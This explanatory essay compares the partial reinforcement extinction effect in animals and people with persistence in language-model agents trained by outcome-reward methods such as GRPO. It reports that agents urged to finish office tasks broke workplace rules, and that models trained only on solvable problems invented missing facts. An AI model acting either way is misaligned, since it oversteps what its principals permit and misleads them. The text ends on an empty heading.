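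Three features of a schedule therefore affect persistence. Longer runs of failure before a reward increase it because they are more like extinction. A pigeon that has to peck 200 times for food has been rewarded after 199 failures, whereas one that has to peck ten times has been rewarded after nine. More switches from failure to reward also increase persistence, because each one strengthens the cue. Finally, varying the length of the runs makes it harder for the animal to notice that the current run is longer than usual. A schedule that alternates failure and reward has many switches, but its runs of failure are short and all the same length.

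In both Capaldi's theory and Amsel's, something that accompanies failure becomes a signal to carry on because reward has followed it. Capaldi's theory does not depend on emotion, so it is easier to apply to a language model that takes a record of its failed attempts as input.

But Capaldi's mechanism may not be enough. Amsel reports that 11-day-old rat pups can learn to run quickly on rewarded trials and slowly on unrewarded ones when the two alternate, if the trials are about eight seconds apart. These pups must be using the last outcome as a cue, yet they do not persist longer after intermittent reward, whereas 14-day-old pups do. Perhaps the younger pups' memories are too brief for Capaldi's mechanism to work properly, or perhaps persistence requires something more, such as the learned frustration that Amsel proposed.

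Rescorla (1999) found a problem for both theories. He trained each pigeon with several signals, some always followed by reward and others only sometimes, and mixed the trials together. Any frustration or memory of failure would then have carried over from one trial to the next, whichever signal came up, so during extinction the birds should have kept responding to all the signals equally. But they kept responding longer to the signals that had only sometimes been followed by reward. Other researchers have since found the same in rats.

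In *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024) propose another explanation, in which unrewarded pecks build up a separate tendency to withhold pecking. This tendency grows quickly at first and then more slowly. A bird with an unreliable signal has already done much of this learning before extinction starts, so its pecking declines slowly once reward stops. A bird with a reliable signal is still in the fast early stage, so its pecking declines more quickly.

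To test this, they showed pigeons coloured rectangles, two of which led to food only a quarter of the time. For one of those two, they removed the key on unrewarded trials, so the birds could not make an unrewarded peck. The birds were slow to stop pecking only for the unreliable signal with the key always present. This fits the proposal, but a simpler reading is that removing the key in effect gave the birds continuous reward, since pecking was rewarded whenever the key was there. The model also predicts that, with enough training, pecking at an unreliable signal would die out even while it still produced food, which Seitz and colleagues acknowledge does not happen in animals.

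### Detecting that the schedule has changed

Another approach treats extinction as a problem of inference. The animal has to work out from a run of failures whether the rewards have stopped or it has had bad luck. Mowrer and Jones suggested a similar idea in 1945, and later researchers developed mathematical versions of it.

Suppose that each trial used to bring a reward with probability p, independently of the others. A run of n unrewarded trials has probability (1 − p)ⁿ if that schedule still holds, and probability 1 if rewards have stopped. The run therefore favours the hypothesis that rewards have stopped by a factor of 1/(1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many unrewarded trials it takes for this factor to reach 100.

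| Old chance of reward per trial | Failures needed for evidence of 100 to 1 | Rewards the animal would have expected in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 4.6 |

An animal that used to get food on nine trials in ten can be fairly sure after two failures in a row that the food has stopped. One that got food on one trial in ten needs 44. On this account, the second animal keeps responding for longer because each failure is weaker evidence that the food has stopped, and its habit need not be any stronger.

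The number of missed rewards, in the last column, varies much less, rising by a factor of about 2.4 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.1. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so the evidence reaches 100 to 1 once np, the number of missed rewards, is about 4.6. An animal that waited for evidence of 10,000 to 1 would need about twice as many failures on every schedule, but the ratio between schedules would hardly change.

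The calculation assumes that rewards come at random. If food came on every tenth trial instead, an animal that could count would know after ten failures in a row that something had changed. This is one reason to expect unpredictable schedules to produce more persistence than regular ones with the same share of rewards, and they generally do.

A real animal also has to estimate p from experience, without knowing when the change might have happened. Gallistel's calculation allows for this by comparing two descriptions of the animal's history. The first has a single reward probability, while the second has a probability before the change, a probability after it and the time of the change. A description with more adjustable numbers can fit more histories, so the calculation penalises it for that flexibility. Even so, the calculated number of trials needed to detect the end of reward is roughly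 proportional to the number of trials per reward in training.

Data from pigeons match this quite well. The birds learned to peck a key that lit up before food came. Some birds got food on every trial, and others on as few as one trial in ten. When the food stopped, the number of trials they took to stop pecking rose roughly in proportion to the earlier number of trials per reward, while the number of expected rewards they missed stayed about the same. In *On rationalism and optimality* (2012), a reply to critics, Gallistel writes that he looked for a theory based on associations that predicted this relationship but found none.

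Rate estimation theory, which Gallistel and John Gibbon published in 2000, builds on this result. It assumes that animals track how often rewards arrive, compare the time since the last reward with the usual interval, and stop when the ratio gets too high. This ratio is the number of expected rewards that the animal has missed. If the limit is five, an animal that is usually rewarded once a minute gives up after five minutes, and one that is usually rewarded every ten minutes gives up after 50. Both stop after missing five expected rewards, so by that measure they are equally persistent.

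This effect does not require emotion or even a brain. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports that Redish and colleagues built a reinforcement learning program that used the time since its last reward to tell situations apart. The program, too, was slower to stop the behaviour after intermittent reward, because its training resembled the extinction phase.

### When an animal notices but carries on

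The idea that animals infer when rewards have stopped explains the difference between schedules better than it explains how long animals persist. Skinner's pigeon made 73,000 unrewarded pecks. At 900 pecks per helping, that is about 81 missed rewards, although a single unrewarded run much longer than 900 pecks was already evidence that rewards had stopped. Gallistel concedes that his calculation does not explain why animals miss so many rewards before they stop.

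In an unpublished experiment, mice learned that a lever slid out for ten seconds before a food pellet arrived. Most of them pressed the lever, though they didn't have to, and they also poked their noses into the food hopper. When the pellets stopped, the mice soon gave up checking the hopper but kept pressing the lever for much longer. Several that had been rewarded intermittently even pressed faster for a while. Giving up on the hopper suggests that the mice had detected the change, so a failure to notice it cannot be the only reason they kept pressing.

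According to Gallistel, the two actions serve different purposes. An animal has no reason to go and collect food it does not expect, but it may benefit from occasionally checking whether a good source has recovered. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, likewise treat the partial reinforcement effect as an evolved strategy for surviving in unpredictable environments. This is plausible, although it is hard to see what a mouse could learn by pressing a lever that had never controlled the food. The safer conclusion is that an animal can persist in one learned behaviour while abandoning another, even when both depended on the same reward.

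### Missed rewards or unrewarded trials?

Intermittent reward usually exposes an animal to unrewarded trials and also reduces how many rewards it gets per minute. Amsel and Capaldi attribute the behaviour's persistence to the unrewarded trials, whereas in rate estimation theory the cause is the lower reward rate. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, tried to separate the two factors in rats that learned to check a food tray during a signal.

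In the first test, one signal always brought one pellet and another always brought two, which changed the rate of reward without adding any unrewarded trials. If persistence depends on the rate of reward, the rats should have persisted longer with the one-pellet signal. They showed no reliable difference, although in the same experiments they did persist longer with a signal that brought food half the time than with one that always did. A defender of rate estimation could reply that two pellets arriving together count as a single, larger reward.

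Their other experiments are harder to answer. The rats learned about a signal, A, which sometimes appeared alone and sometimes with another signal, X. The table shows the two arrangements.

| Signal that always brought food | Signal that sometimes did | Result in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | A with X | Rats persisted longer with A and X together |
| A with X | A alone | No difference |

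If persistence depended on how often each signal had been followed by reward, responding to the less reliable signal should have lasted longer in both cases. It did so only when the less reliable signal was the combination. Harris and colleagues explain the asymmetry by what the rats learned on unrewarded trials. When A alone was unreliable, the rats learned to tolerate failure in the presence of A, and this learning carried over to the combination because it included A. When the combination was unreliable, X was present on every unrewarded trial and could become the cue for persisting, so A alone did not prompt persistence.

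Chan's doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, also found that giving intermittently trained rats more trials in extinction eliminated their extra persistence, but lengthening the trials without adding more did not. If rats were only measuring time without food, longer trials should have eliminated it too. However, Chan found extra persistence when food kept arriving at a much lower rate than before. Chan argues that rats learn both the usual outcome of a trial and the expected time to the next reward.

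Intermittent reward may not make behaviour slower to disappear in mice. In Sanderson, Austen and colleagues' *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (2025), one signal lasted 20 seconds on average and always ended with food, while another lasted ten seconds on average and ended with food half the time, so both brought the same amount of food per second. The mice checked the tray less in the seconds after the second signal ended, which shows they had learned it was less reliable. But when the food stopped, they lost interest in both signals at about the same speed.

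The evidence for no difference was fairly weak. The two extinction experiments, which used 31 and 16 mice, favoured it by factors of only about two or three on the researchers' own measure. Other studies have found the partial reinforcement effect in mice when the rates of food were unequal, as rate estimation theory predicts. Rats also track rates. *Information, certainty, and learning* reports that rats checked the tray during a signal at about 22 times the rate at which food arrived, over a tenfold range of rates. Overall, it seems likely that the rate of reward largely determines how much an animal responds, and that in rats, failing in the presence of a particular cue has a separate effect on how long they keep responding.

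### When more frequent reward makes behaviour last longer

The experiments so far mostly compare reward on every trial with reward on some trials. But when experiments compare two intermittent schedules, the behaviour rewarded more often is often the slower one to disappear. In a typical design, a pigeon pecks a key that is sometimes red and sometimes green, and food arrives more often when the key is red. After the food stops, pecking declines more slowly on the red key, as a proportion of its earlier rate. Giving the bird extra food during the red periods, whether or not it pecks, also makes its pecking on the red key more persistent.

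John Nevin's behavioural momentum theory compares a rewarded behaviour to a moving object. The rate of responding is like the object's velocity, and the history of reward in a situation is like its mass, which makes it hard to slow down. According to Hochman and Erev's *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), the theory explains conflicting results by giving intermittent reward two opposing effects. It weakens a behaviour because the rate of reward is lower, but it also slows extinction because the end of reward is harder to detect, and the schedules determine which effect is stronger.

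A common version of the theory puts this in an equation:

ln(Bₜ / B₀) = −t(c + dr) / √r

Here B₀ is the rate of responding before extinction, Bₜ is the rate after t sessions of extinction, and r is the number of rewards per hour in training. The constant c represents the effect of responses no longer producing reward. The term dr represents how different the situation seems without the rewards, and it is larger when rewards were more frequent. Dividing by √r represents the resistance to extinction that frequent rewards in training provide.

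If c = 1 and d = 0.01, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, then after five sessions a pigeon that used to get 25 rewards an hour responds at 29 per cent of its old rate. One that used to get 100 an hour responds at 37 per cent, so the richer schedule produces more persistence. But one that used to get 900 an hour, or one every four seconds, responds at only 19 per cent. The pigeon that got 100 an hour therefore persists more than the one that got 900, which is the ordinary partial reinforcement effect. The equation can fit both results, but because its constants are adjustable, it could fit many others too.

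The result can also depend on how one measures persistence. Suppose one pigeon needs 100 pecks for each reward and quits after missing five rewards, while another needs ten pecks and quits after missing eight. The first has made 500 unrewarded pecks and the second only 80, so the first looks much more persistent if one counts pecks but less persistent if one counts missed rewards. Testing both schedules on the same animal does not always reverse the effect, since Rescorla did this and still found that behaviour disappeared more slowly after intermittent reward.

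### Intermittent pay for people

A behaviour that survives longer without reward may have been weaker to begin with. Hochman and Erev wanted to explain why field studies had not confirmed the advantages of intermittent reward found in the laboratory. Yukl and colleagues, for example, found that tree planters were less productive when they received incentives only some of the time. Hochman and Erev had adults choose repeatedly between options and used rewards to promote one of them. During training, people rewarded intermittently for choosing that option chose it less often than people rewarded every time. After the rewards stopped, they chose it more often than the other group, but this gain was much smaller than the earlier loss.

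Their other experiment varied how attractive the alternative was. Intermittent reward reduced the total number of times people chose the promoted option, across training and extinction, when the alternative was fairly attractive, but increased it when the alternative was unattractive. Most animal experiments on extinction resemble the second case, because a rat in a bare box has little else to do.

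A simple model fitted the choices in both experiments. It assumes that people recall times when the recent outcomes were similar and choose whatever brought the most reward then. The model fitted best when similarity was judged by the last four outcomes. Someone who has always been rewarded has never experienced four failures in a row, while someone rewarded only intermittently may remember a reward following such a run. The model is close to Capaldi's theory, with choice in place of a conditioned response.

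Hogarth and Villeval (2010), in *Intermittent Reinforcement and the Persistence of Behavior*, tested the effect on paid work. They asked 210 people, mostly students in Lyon, to count letters in meaningless paragraphs during two-minute periods. One group earned one point per correct answer in every period. A second group earned three points per correct answer in every third period, and a third group earned the same in a random third of the periods, so possible earnings were almost the same for all groups. After 15 compulsory periods, participants could leave whenever they liked, and each further period cost one point to start. Participants were not told that all pay would stop after period 20 or that the experiment would end at period 35.

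| | Paid every period | Paid every third period | Paid at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 89 | 36 | 85 |
| Left before pay stopped | 20% | 25% | 36% |
| Still working at period 35 | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Average last period | 23.2 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Average number of correct answers | 66.9 | 84.3 | 80.8 |
| Average final points | 37.3 | 33.4 | 35.7 |

(The figures for correct answers come from 106 of the participants, because of a recording error in the early sessions.)

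After the pay stopped, both intermittent groups worked longer than the group that had been paid every time. They also kept up their effort, while the people in that group who stayed on gave far fewer correct answers per period. Persisting cost the intermittent groups money because they paid to enter periods that earned nothing, but the differences in final points were small and not quite statistically significant.

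In the group with continuous pay, people most often left after period 22, when they had missed two payments. In the group paid every third period, the next payments would have fallen in periods 23 and 26, and people most often left after period 26, also after two missed payments. This would fit with people, like Gallistel's pigeons, counting missed rewards instead of unrewarded attempts. It is only suggestive, because just six or so people in the second group left at that point. That group also showed no sign of having learned the pattern of payments, as its members worked no harder in the periods when pay was due.

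Hogarth and Villeval also worked out that a rational participant who gave equal weight to every past period, and assumed that the chance of payment was constant, would have continued to the end under either continuous or every-third-period pay. Leaving earlier makes sense for someone who relies on only the last few periods. The people who left soon after the pay stopped may therefore have been relying on recent periods, or they may have suspected that the rules could change.

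Random pay produced the widest spread of behaviour. More than a third of that group left before the pay stopped. Of those who remained, about 31 per cent were still working at period 35, compared with under 3 per cent of those who remained under continuous pay. But random pay had already driven away many of the people least willing to work unpaid, so some of the extra persistence may come from who stayed rather than from anything intermittent pay taught them.

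## Does reinforcement learning with sparse outcome rewards create the same conditions?

Both theories depend on what an animal was doing, and what it had just experienced, when it was rewarded. Whether they apply to an AI agent therefore depends on which actions training strengthens and what the agent experienced before taking them. The formula used to update the model's weights determines much of this, because it sets how much credit each action gets.

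### The update rule

Researchers call a model's rule for choosing its next action, given everything it has seen so far, its policy. The most basic way to train a policy on its own attempts is a method called REINFORCE, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, describe in their survey of the field. When the only reward is a score at the end of the attempt, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the update follows

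∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (R − b) ].

θ is the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average score that a model with those weights gets. ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model takes action aₜ at step t, given sₜ, the record of the attempt so far. R is the attempt's score and b is the baseline, so R − b is the advantage. The sum covers every step of an attempt, and E means the average over many attempts. The training program moves the weights a small distance in this direction, which favours the actions in attempts that beat the baseline.

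*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the common version that compares several attempts at the same task, known as GRPO. It also rescales the advantage, which for attempt i is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where Rᵢ is its score, μ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores differ. Every token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote in attempt i gets the same advantage. The table gives the values for groups of eight attempts that score 1 or 0.

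| Successes out of eight | μ | σ | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no update | none |

A lone success gets seven times as much credit as each success in a group with only one failure. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update for the whole group is

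g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋),

where s̄₊ is the average direction that would make the successful attempts more likely, and s̄₋ is the same for the failed ones. The size of the update therefore depends on how much the attempts disagree, and its direction depends on how the successes differed from the failures.

If all eight attempts fail, σ is zero and the group's rewards do not change the model. (In some versions, a separate term still pulls the model back towards an earlier copy of itself.) The model therefore does not learn to stop from an impossible training task. Even if seven attempts each made 40 useless tries and the eighth gave up at once, all eight would score zero, so training would not favour the one that gave up.

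Using the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight attempts would be all correct or all incorrect. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards these groups and draws new tasks until every group in the batch contains both correct and incorrect attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends this for mathematics, although the discarded attempts still use computing time. Because every attempt at an impossible task fails, this procedure removes such tasks from training altogether.

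Food on every trial gives a rat a strong habit, but a model that solves a task on every attempt learns nothing further from it. Only tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails change its weights, so at the level of whole attempts, the reward is intermittent in all the training that has an effect.

That alone would not make a model persistent in the way theories of intermittent reward describe. The model starts each attempt with no record of earlier ones, so having failed the same task before cannot become a cue. A series of failed tries within one attempt that eventually succeeds is a closer counterpart to a rat's unrewarded runs.

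### What happens to the failed tries

When only one of the eight attempts succeeds, everything in it gets an advantage of +2.65, including the failed repairs. But training doesn't always strengthen trying again. If the agent tried again five times in every attempt and one happened to succeed, trying again was as common in the failures as in the success, so the positive and negative advantages roughly cancel.

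Training strengthens trying again when the agent gives up in some of the group's attempts. Suppose the agent's first try fails in all eight attempts. It stops in four and tries again in the other four, succeeding in one. The four decisions to try again then have a total advantage of 2.65 − 3 × 0.38, or about 1.51, while the four decisions to stop total −1.51. Training strengthens trying again, despite its three failures, because stopping failed every time.

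This comparison also affects learned industriousness. Clay and colleagues argued that rewarding only success can make effort less attractive, because hard tasks take more effort and people fail at them more often. A group-relative method compares attempts at the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. If longer work on a problem succeeds more often than shorter work, training strengthens longer work, even if most attempts fail. In this respect, outcome training rewards effort more consistently than everyday life does.

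*DeepSeekMath*'s original version of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If a 1,000-token failure and a 10,000-token failure have the same advantage, they carry the same total penalty, so each token of the longer one is penalised a tenth as much. The division also weakens the credit for each token of a long success, so the overall effect on persistence could be positive or negative. *DAPO*'s system instead averages over all the tokens in a batch, so tokens in longer attempts no longer count for less.

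Developers can also score each step separately. *DeepSeekMath* tested this by giving each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, and found that it worked better than scoring only the outcome. A failed step then gets its own low score, although high scores on later steps can still offset it.

### A model of trying again or stopping

A simple mathematical model makes it easier to see which decisions get trained. An agent tries a task once. After k failures, it either stops and scores 0 or tries again and succeeds with probability q. Success ends the episode and scores 1, and there is no penalty for trying.

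Training can change what the agent does after k failures only if some episodes reach k failures. The table shows how often this happens for an agent that always tries again.

| Chance of success per try (q) | Attempts with at least one failure | With at least five | With at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.001% | practically 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 17% | 3% |
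| 0.1 | 90% | 59% | 35% |

If q is 1, the agent never fails, so training never shapes what it does after a failure. If q is 0.3, about 17 per cent of attempts (0.7⁵) include at least five failures and still end in reward, so the agent is repeatedly rewarded for continuing after five failures.

An agent does not start out this persistent. If it begins by stopping half the time after each failure, only about 1 per cent of its attempts reach a fifth failure when q is 0.3. As it learns to continue after one failure, it reaches a second more often and so can learn to continue after that too, and the same process can extend to longer runs of failure.

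The process can also get stuck, because an agent that always stops after three failures never finds out that a fourth try would have worked. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated agents that had learned to avoid a threat. The agents stayed cautious after the researchers removed the setting that had caused the avoidance. Caution still earned enough reward that they never revisited the situations that would have shown it was unnecessary.

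The model's predictions are close to those of Capaldi's theory, in which reward after a run of failures makes the memory of those failures a cue for responding. The record of failed tries takes the place of the rat's memory. An agent that often fails before it succeeds should learn to continue through long runs of failure, as rats do.

But outcome training should reinforce persistence at more stages than Capaldi's mechanism does. A rat that finds food after five failures develops a stronger tendency to run when it remembers five failures. If an agent succeeds after five failures, training strengthens its decision to continue after each one.

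The two accounts also differ on subjects that have always succeeded. A rat that has always found food soon stops running when the food is gone. For an agent trained with q equal to 1, the update rule does not determine what the agent does after its first failure. It will do whatever it learned from other training tasks or from text, which could mean stopping at once or carrying on for hours. Neural networks also generalise, so training on runs of five failures will probably change behaviour after six. The formula does not determine how far this extends, so it has to be tested by experiment.

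### When giving up earns more

In this model an agent never gains by stopping, because another try is free and might work. To make stopping worthwhile, suppose that a fifth of tasks are impossible, that each try on the others succeeds with probability 0.3, and that every try costs 0.05 points. The agent cannot tell in advance which tasks are impossible. After k failures, the chance that the task is possible is

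pₖ = 0.8 × 0.7ᵏ / (0.8 × 0.7ᵏ + 0.2),

and the next try succeeds with probability 0.3pₖ. Another try is worth making as long as this is more than 0.05.

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is possible | Chance that the next try succeeds | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24% | try |
| 3 | 58% | 17% | try |
| 6 | 32% | 9.6% | try |
| 8 | 19% | 5.6% | try |
| 9 | 14% | 4.2% | stop |

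The best policy stops after nine failures. Looking one try ahead is enough to work this out, because the chance of success only falls. With a penalty of 0.10 per try, the best policy stops after six failures, and with a penalty of 0.01 it stops after 14. With no penalty it never stops, since even a tiny chance of success is worth more than the zero it would get for stopping.

A sparse outcome reward with nothing else added does not penalize effort. This suggests a third explanation of persistent agents, alongside learned industriousness and the partial reinforcement effect: they persist because persisting earns the most reward. This explanation does not require effort to become pleasant or a new run of failures to resemble an old one. Almost any training method that was good at raising the reward would push an agent toward persistence.

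The explanation covers what training selects for, but not the mechanism behind the behavior. The policy of never stopping could be carried out by a disposition triggered by error messages or by a represented goal. The explanation may also help explain why pigeons miss so many rewards before they quit, which Gallistel could not account for. A hungry bird in a bare box loses almost nothing by pecking again.

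Developers limit how many steps or tokens an attempt can use, but such a limit does not penalise each extra try. An agent that can make 50 tries loses nothing by using all 50, unless it needs the room for something else. *What Broke & Why* also advises against giving the full penalty to an answer that ran out of room, on the grounds that it was cut off and not wrong. This is sensible for long mathematical arguments, but it could favour agents that keep going until they reach the limit. If a developer left such attempts out of the update entirely, these agents would avoid the −0.38 they would get for giving up.

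Real agents also fall short of the best policy, which would respond to evidence about whether another try could work. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, that repeated an invalid action and got the same failure message until its steps ran out. Even without a penalty, another try is only worth making if it has some chance of success, and this one had none. The reward neither favoured nor discouraged the repetition.

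According to *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents that search for information recognise useless results but rarely stop searching because of them, and training with outcome rewards did not teach one such agent, Search-R1, to stop. This is what one would expect if searching again carried no penalty. But most of the other models tested, all with seven to eight billion weights, also failed to stop, so the reward may not be the cause.

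Training can even make an agent respond less to what it finds. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question a simulated patient, then replaced all the patient's answers with "Unknown". The untrained model's score fell from 41.25 to 30.5, but the trained model's fell only from 61 to 55.5. The trained model also stuck more closely to its first judgement. If training weakens the influence of feedback in other tasks too, an agent might continue because repeated failures hardly affect it, rather than because it has learned to persist after failure or has estimated its chances soundly.

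### Length penalties and rewards for abstaining

Whether a length penalty teaches an agent to give up depends on whether the penalty applies to failures. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents with a penalty that applies only to completed tasks. A success earns 1 point if it takes up to 12 steps and loses 0.02 for each further step, down to a minimum of 0.3. A success after 20 steps earns 0.84, and one after 100 steps earns 0.3. This gives the agent a reason to finish quickly but no reason to stop trying, because even a late success earns more than a failure. Discounting, which multiplies later rewards by a smaller number, also gives the agent no reason to stop when stopping earns zero.

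The same reward also has a repetition penalty, which sets the score to zero if the agent makes four or more identical tool calls. This discourages exact repetition, though the agent can still try variations. An unfinished task earns up to 0.3 for the required actions the agent completed. Without this partial credit, 38 per cent of the training tasks would have given every attempt the same score.

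*Bench2Robust* deliberately includes unsolvable tasks but gives no positive reward for correctly declining them. Giving up too soon on a solvable task forfeits the points for completing it. The researchers supply extra rules that include an instruction to stop after trying every route, so they do not treat the unsolvable tasks as evidence that the reward taught the agent to abstain.

Dupty and colleagues' penalty does apply to failures. They subtract a fixed amount whenever an action produces an observation that the agent has already seen in the same attempt. In ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, this improved success rates and reduced invalid and repeated actions. In effect, it penalizes useless tries that produce the same observation, but not those that each return a different error message.

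A penalty of this kind also lets the agent learn from impossible tasks. Suppose that eight attempts at an impossible task each lose 0.05 points per try, and that four of them stop after two tries and four after ten. Their scores are −0.10 and −0.50, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Training then strengthens stopping early, whereas without the penalty all eight attempts would score the same and provide no training signal.

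Another approach is to reward the agent for saying that it cannot answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered mathematics and logic problems so that each lacked a fact needed for a unique answer. The agent earns 1 point for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for giving an answer in terms of the unknown quantity and 0.3 for declining to answer. It loses 0.3 points for an answer based on a stated assumption and 1 point for an answer that invents the missing fact without saying so. The table compares versions of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on a test of 274 such problems.

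| Training | Score, 8B model | Score, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 29.20 |
| Reward for correct answers only, all problems solvable | 8.66 | 5.29 |
| Also rewarded for "I don't know" on unsolvable problems | 48.72 | 49.43 |
| Graded reward for asking, conditioning or abstaining | 51.73 | 57.20 |

Training only on solvable problems made the models much more likely to force an answer. Adding unsolvable problems and rewarding a suitable response more than reversed this, but slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary problems. The 8B model answered 91.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics questions correctly when trained with the graded reward, compared with 93.85 per cent when rewarded only for correct answers. The test for forced answers uses the same categories as the graded reward, which gives models trained with that reward some advantage over those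 trained with the simpler "I don't know" reward. This explains little of the gap between either group and the models rewarded only for correct answers.

These problems call for a single answer, so the results concern guessing more than retrying. The try-or-stop model suggests that a reward for abstaining would affect retrying less than one might expect. Suppose an agent gets 0.3 points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, no matter when it does so. If there is no penalty for trying, it should use every try it has before reporting failure, because waiting doesn't reduce the reward. If there is a penalty of 0.05 points per try, that penalty determines when it should stop, which is still after nine failures. The reward changes only what it does at that point. Giving the agent 0.3 points for stopping on any task, solvable or not, would make it stop earlier, but only after eight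 failures instead of nine.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

An agent's weights normally stay fixed in use, so a run of failures does not extinguish learned behavior, and only the record of the current task can change what the agent does. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds that this record may also be unreliable, since a model's use of information can depend strongly on where it appears in a long input. Fifty recorded failures may therefore influence an agent less than fifty failures would influence an animal.

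Learned industriousness is harder to apply, because it depends on reward making the sensation of effort less unpleasant, and language models have no known sensation of effort. The law of least effort also has no obvious counterpart, since a pure outcome reward gives the same score to a success in ten steps and a success in 1,000.

Training could still produce something that looks like industriousness. The model might represent different problems with some of the same internal features, such as signs that the problem is hard or that the current answer is doubtful, and training could strengthen continued work whenever those features appear. The habit would then transfer to new tasks that share them. Eisenberger's theory also predicts transfer, but explains it by effort gaining secondary reward value, so transfer alone would not show that effort had gained such value.

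Unlike a laboratory rat, a model has also been trained on a great deal of human writing before reinforcement learning starts, including accounts of people who kept trying. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that trace the reflective behaviour of trained models, such as going back over their own reasoning, to the model before reinforcement learning. They also describe a dispute about how much reinforcement learning adds. When Yue and colleagues let models answer each question many times, the original models eventually solved more problems than the trained ones, which suggests that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. Other researchers found that sufficiently long training produced solutions the original model lacked. In either case, some of an agent's persistence could be imitation that reinforcement learning has only amplified.

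Finally, many agents persist because someone told them to. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on office tasks with and without encouragement to finish. In the encouraged runs, the agent was told at the start to see the task through, and up to six automatic messages sent it back to work when it stopped early. With encouragement, the median number of tool calls per run rose from 22 to 41, though no model's weights changed.

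Part of this increase is mechanical, since an agent that keeps being sent back will make more calls. But the opening instructions also had their own effect. The agents broke more workplace rules when encouraged to finish, and in half of the cases where only the encouraged agent broke a rule, it did so before receiving any automatic message. Lee and colleagues note that guidance on writing prompts recommends such instructions. Unlike pigeons in experiments, agents receive instructions, so anyone who wants to explain an agent's persistence by its training has to check its instructions first.

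### Has anyone tested the effect in artificial agents?

Researchers have reproduced the partial reinforcement effect in small artificial systems, such as the program by Redish and colleagues. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017) built a neural network in *Affective–associative two-process theory* that learned to expect both rewards and their omission. Both expectations influenced its choice of response.

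Lowe's network reproduced two experiments with opposite results. In one, rats pressed a different lever for each of two signals and kept responding longer to the signal that had brought food only half the time. In the other, people used the same response for both signals and persisted longer with the one that had always brought reward. In the network, the expectation of a missing reward could sustain the intermittently rewarded response only if that response differed from the response to the other signal. This is a useful account of when the effect should reverse, but Lowe and colleagues designed the network to explain these results, so its success does not show that agents trained for practical work would behave the same way.

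No one appears to have published a test of the partial reinforcement effect in a language model, though some experiments come close. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models tasks designed for rodents, including a simulated conditioning chamber in which one model succeeded every time. It measures whether models solve the tasks, not how long they continue after reward stops. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) tests a different finding, Edward Tolman's discovery that rats learn about a maze before there is any food in it. Models that explored without reward and then trained with it did slightly better than models rewarded throughout, although the pattern was weaker in a larger model.

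In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), language models encounter long runs of success with rare, unpredictable failures. The paper notes that this resembles a variable-ratio schedule but does not interpret the results as conditioning, because research on schedules concerns subjects that are motivated to obtain a reward. That caution is reasonable for an account of what the models experience, but the effect can still be tested in training, because reinforcement does not require the subject to want anything.

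Such a test could also separate the effects of reward history from the third explanation. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same kinds of task, with no penalty per try. Each try would succeed with probability 0.9 for the first copy and 0.3 for the second. The best policy would be the same for both, since neither would ever gain by stopping. But the first copy would almost never fail five times in a row during training, while the second would do so in up to 17 per cent of its attempts at a task. The researchers would then fix the weights, give both copies the same instructions and tasks on which nothing works, and count the tries. If the second copy kept going longer, the difference would have to come from its experience of failure before reward.

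## Does persistence trained on some tasks carry over to others in language models?

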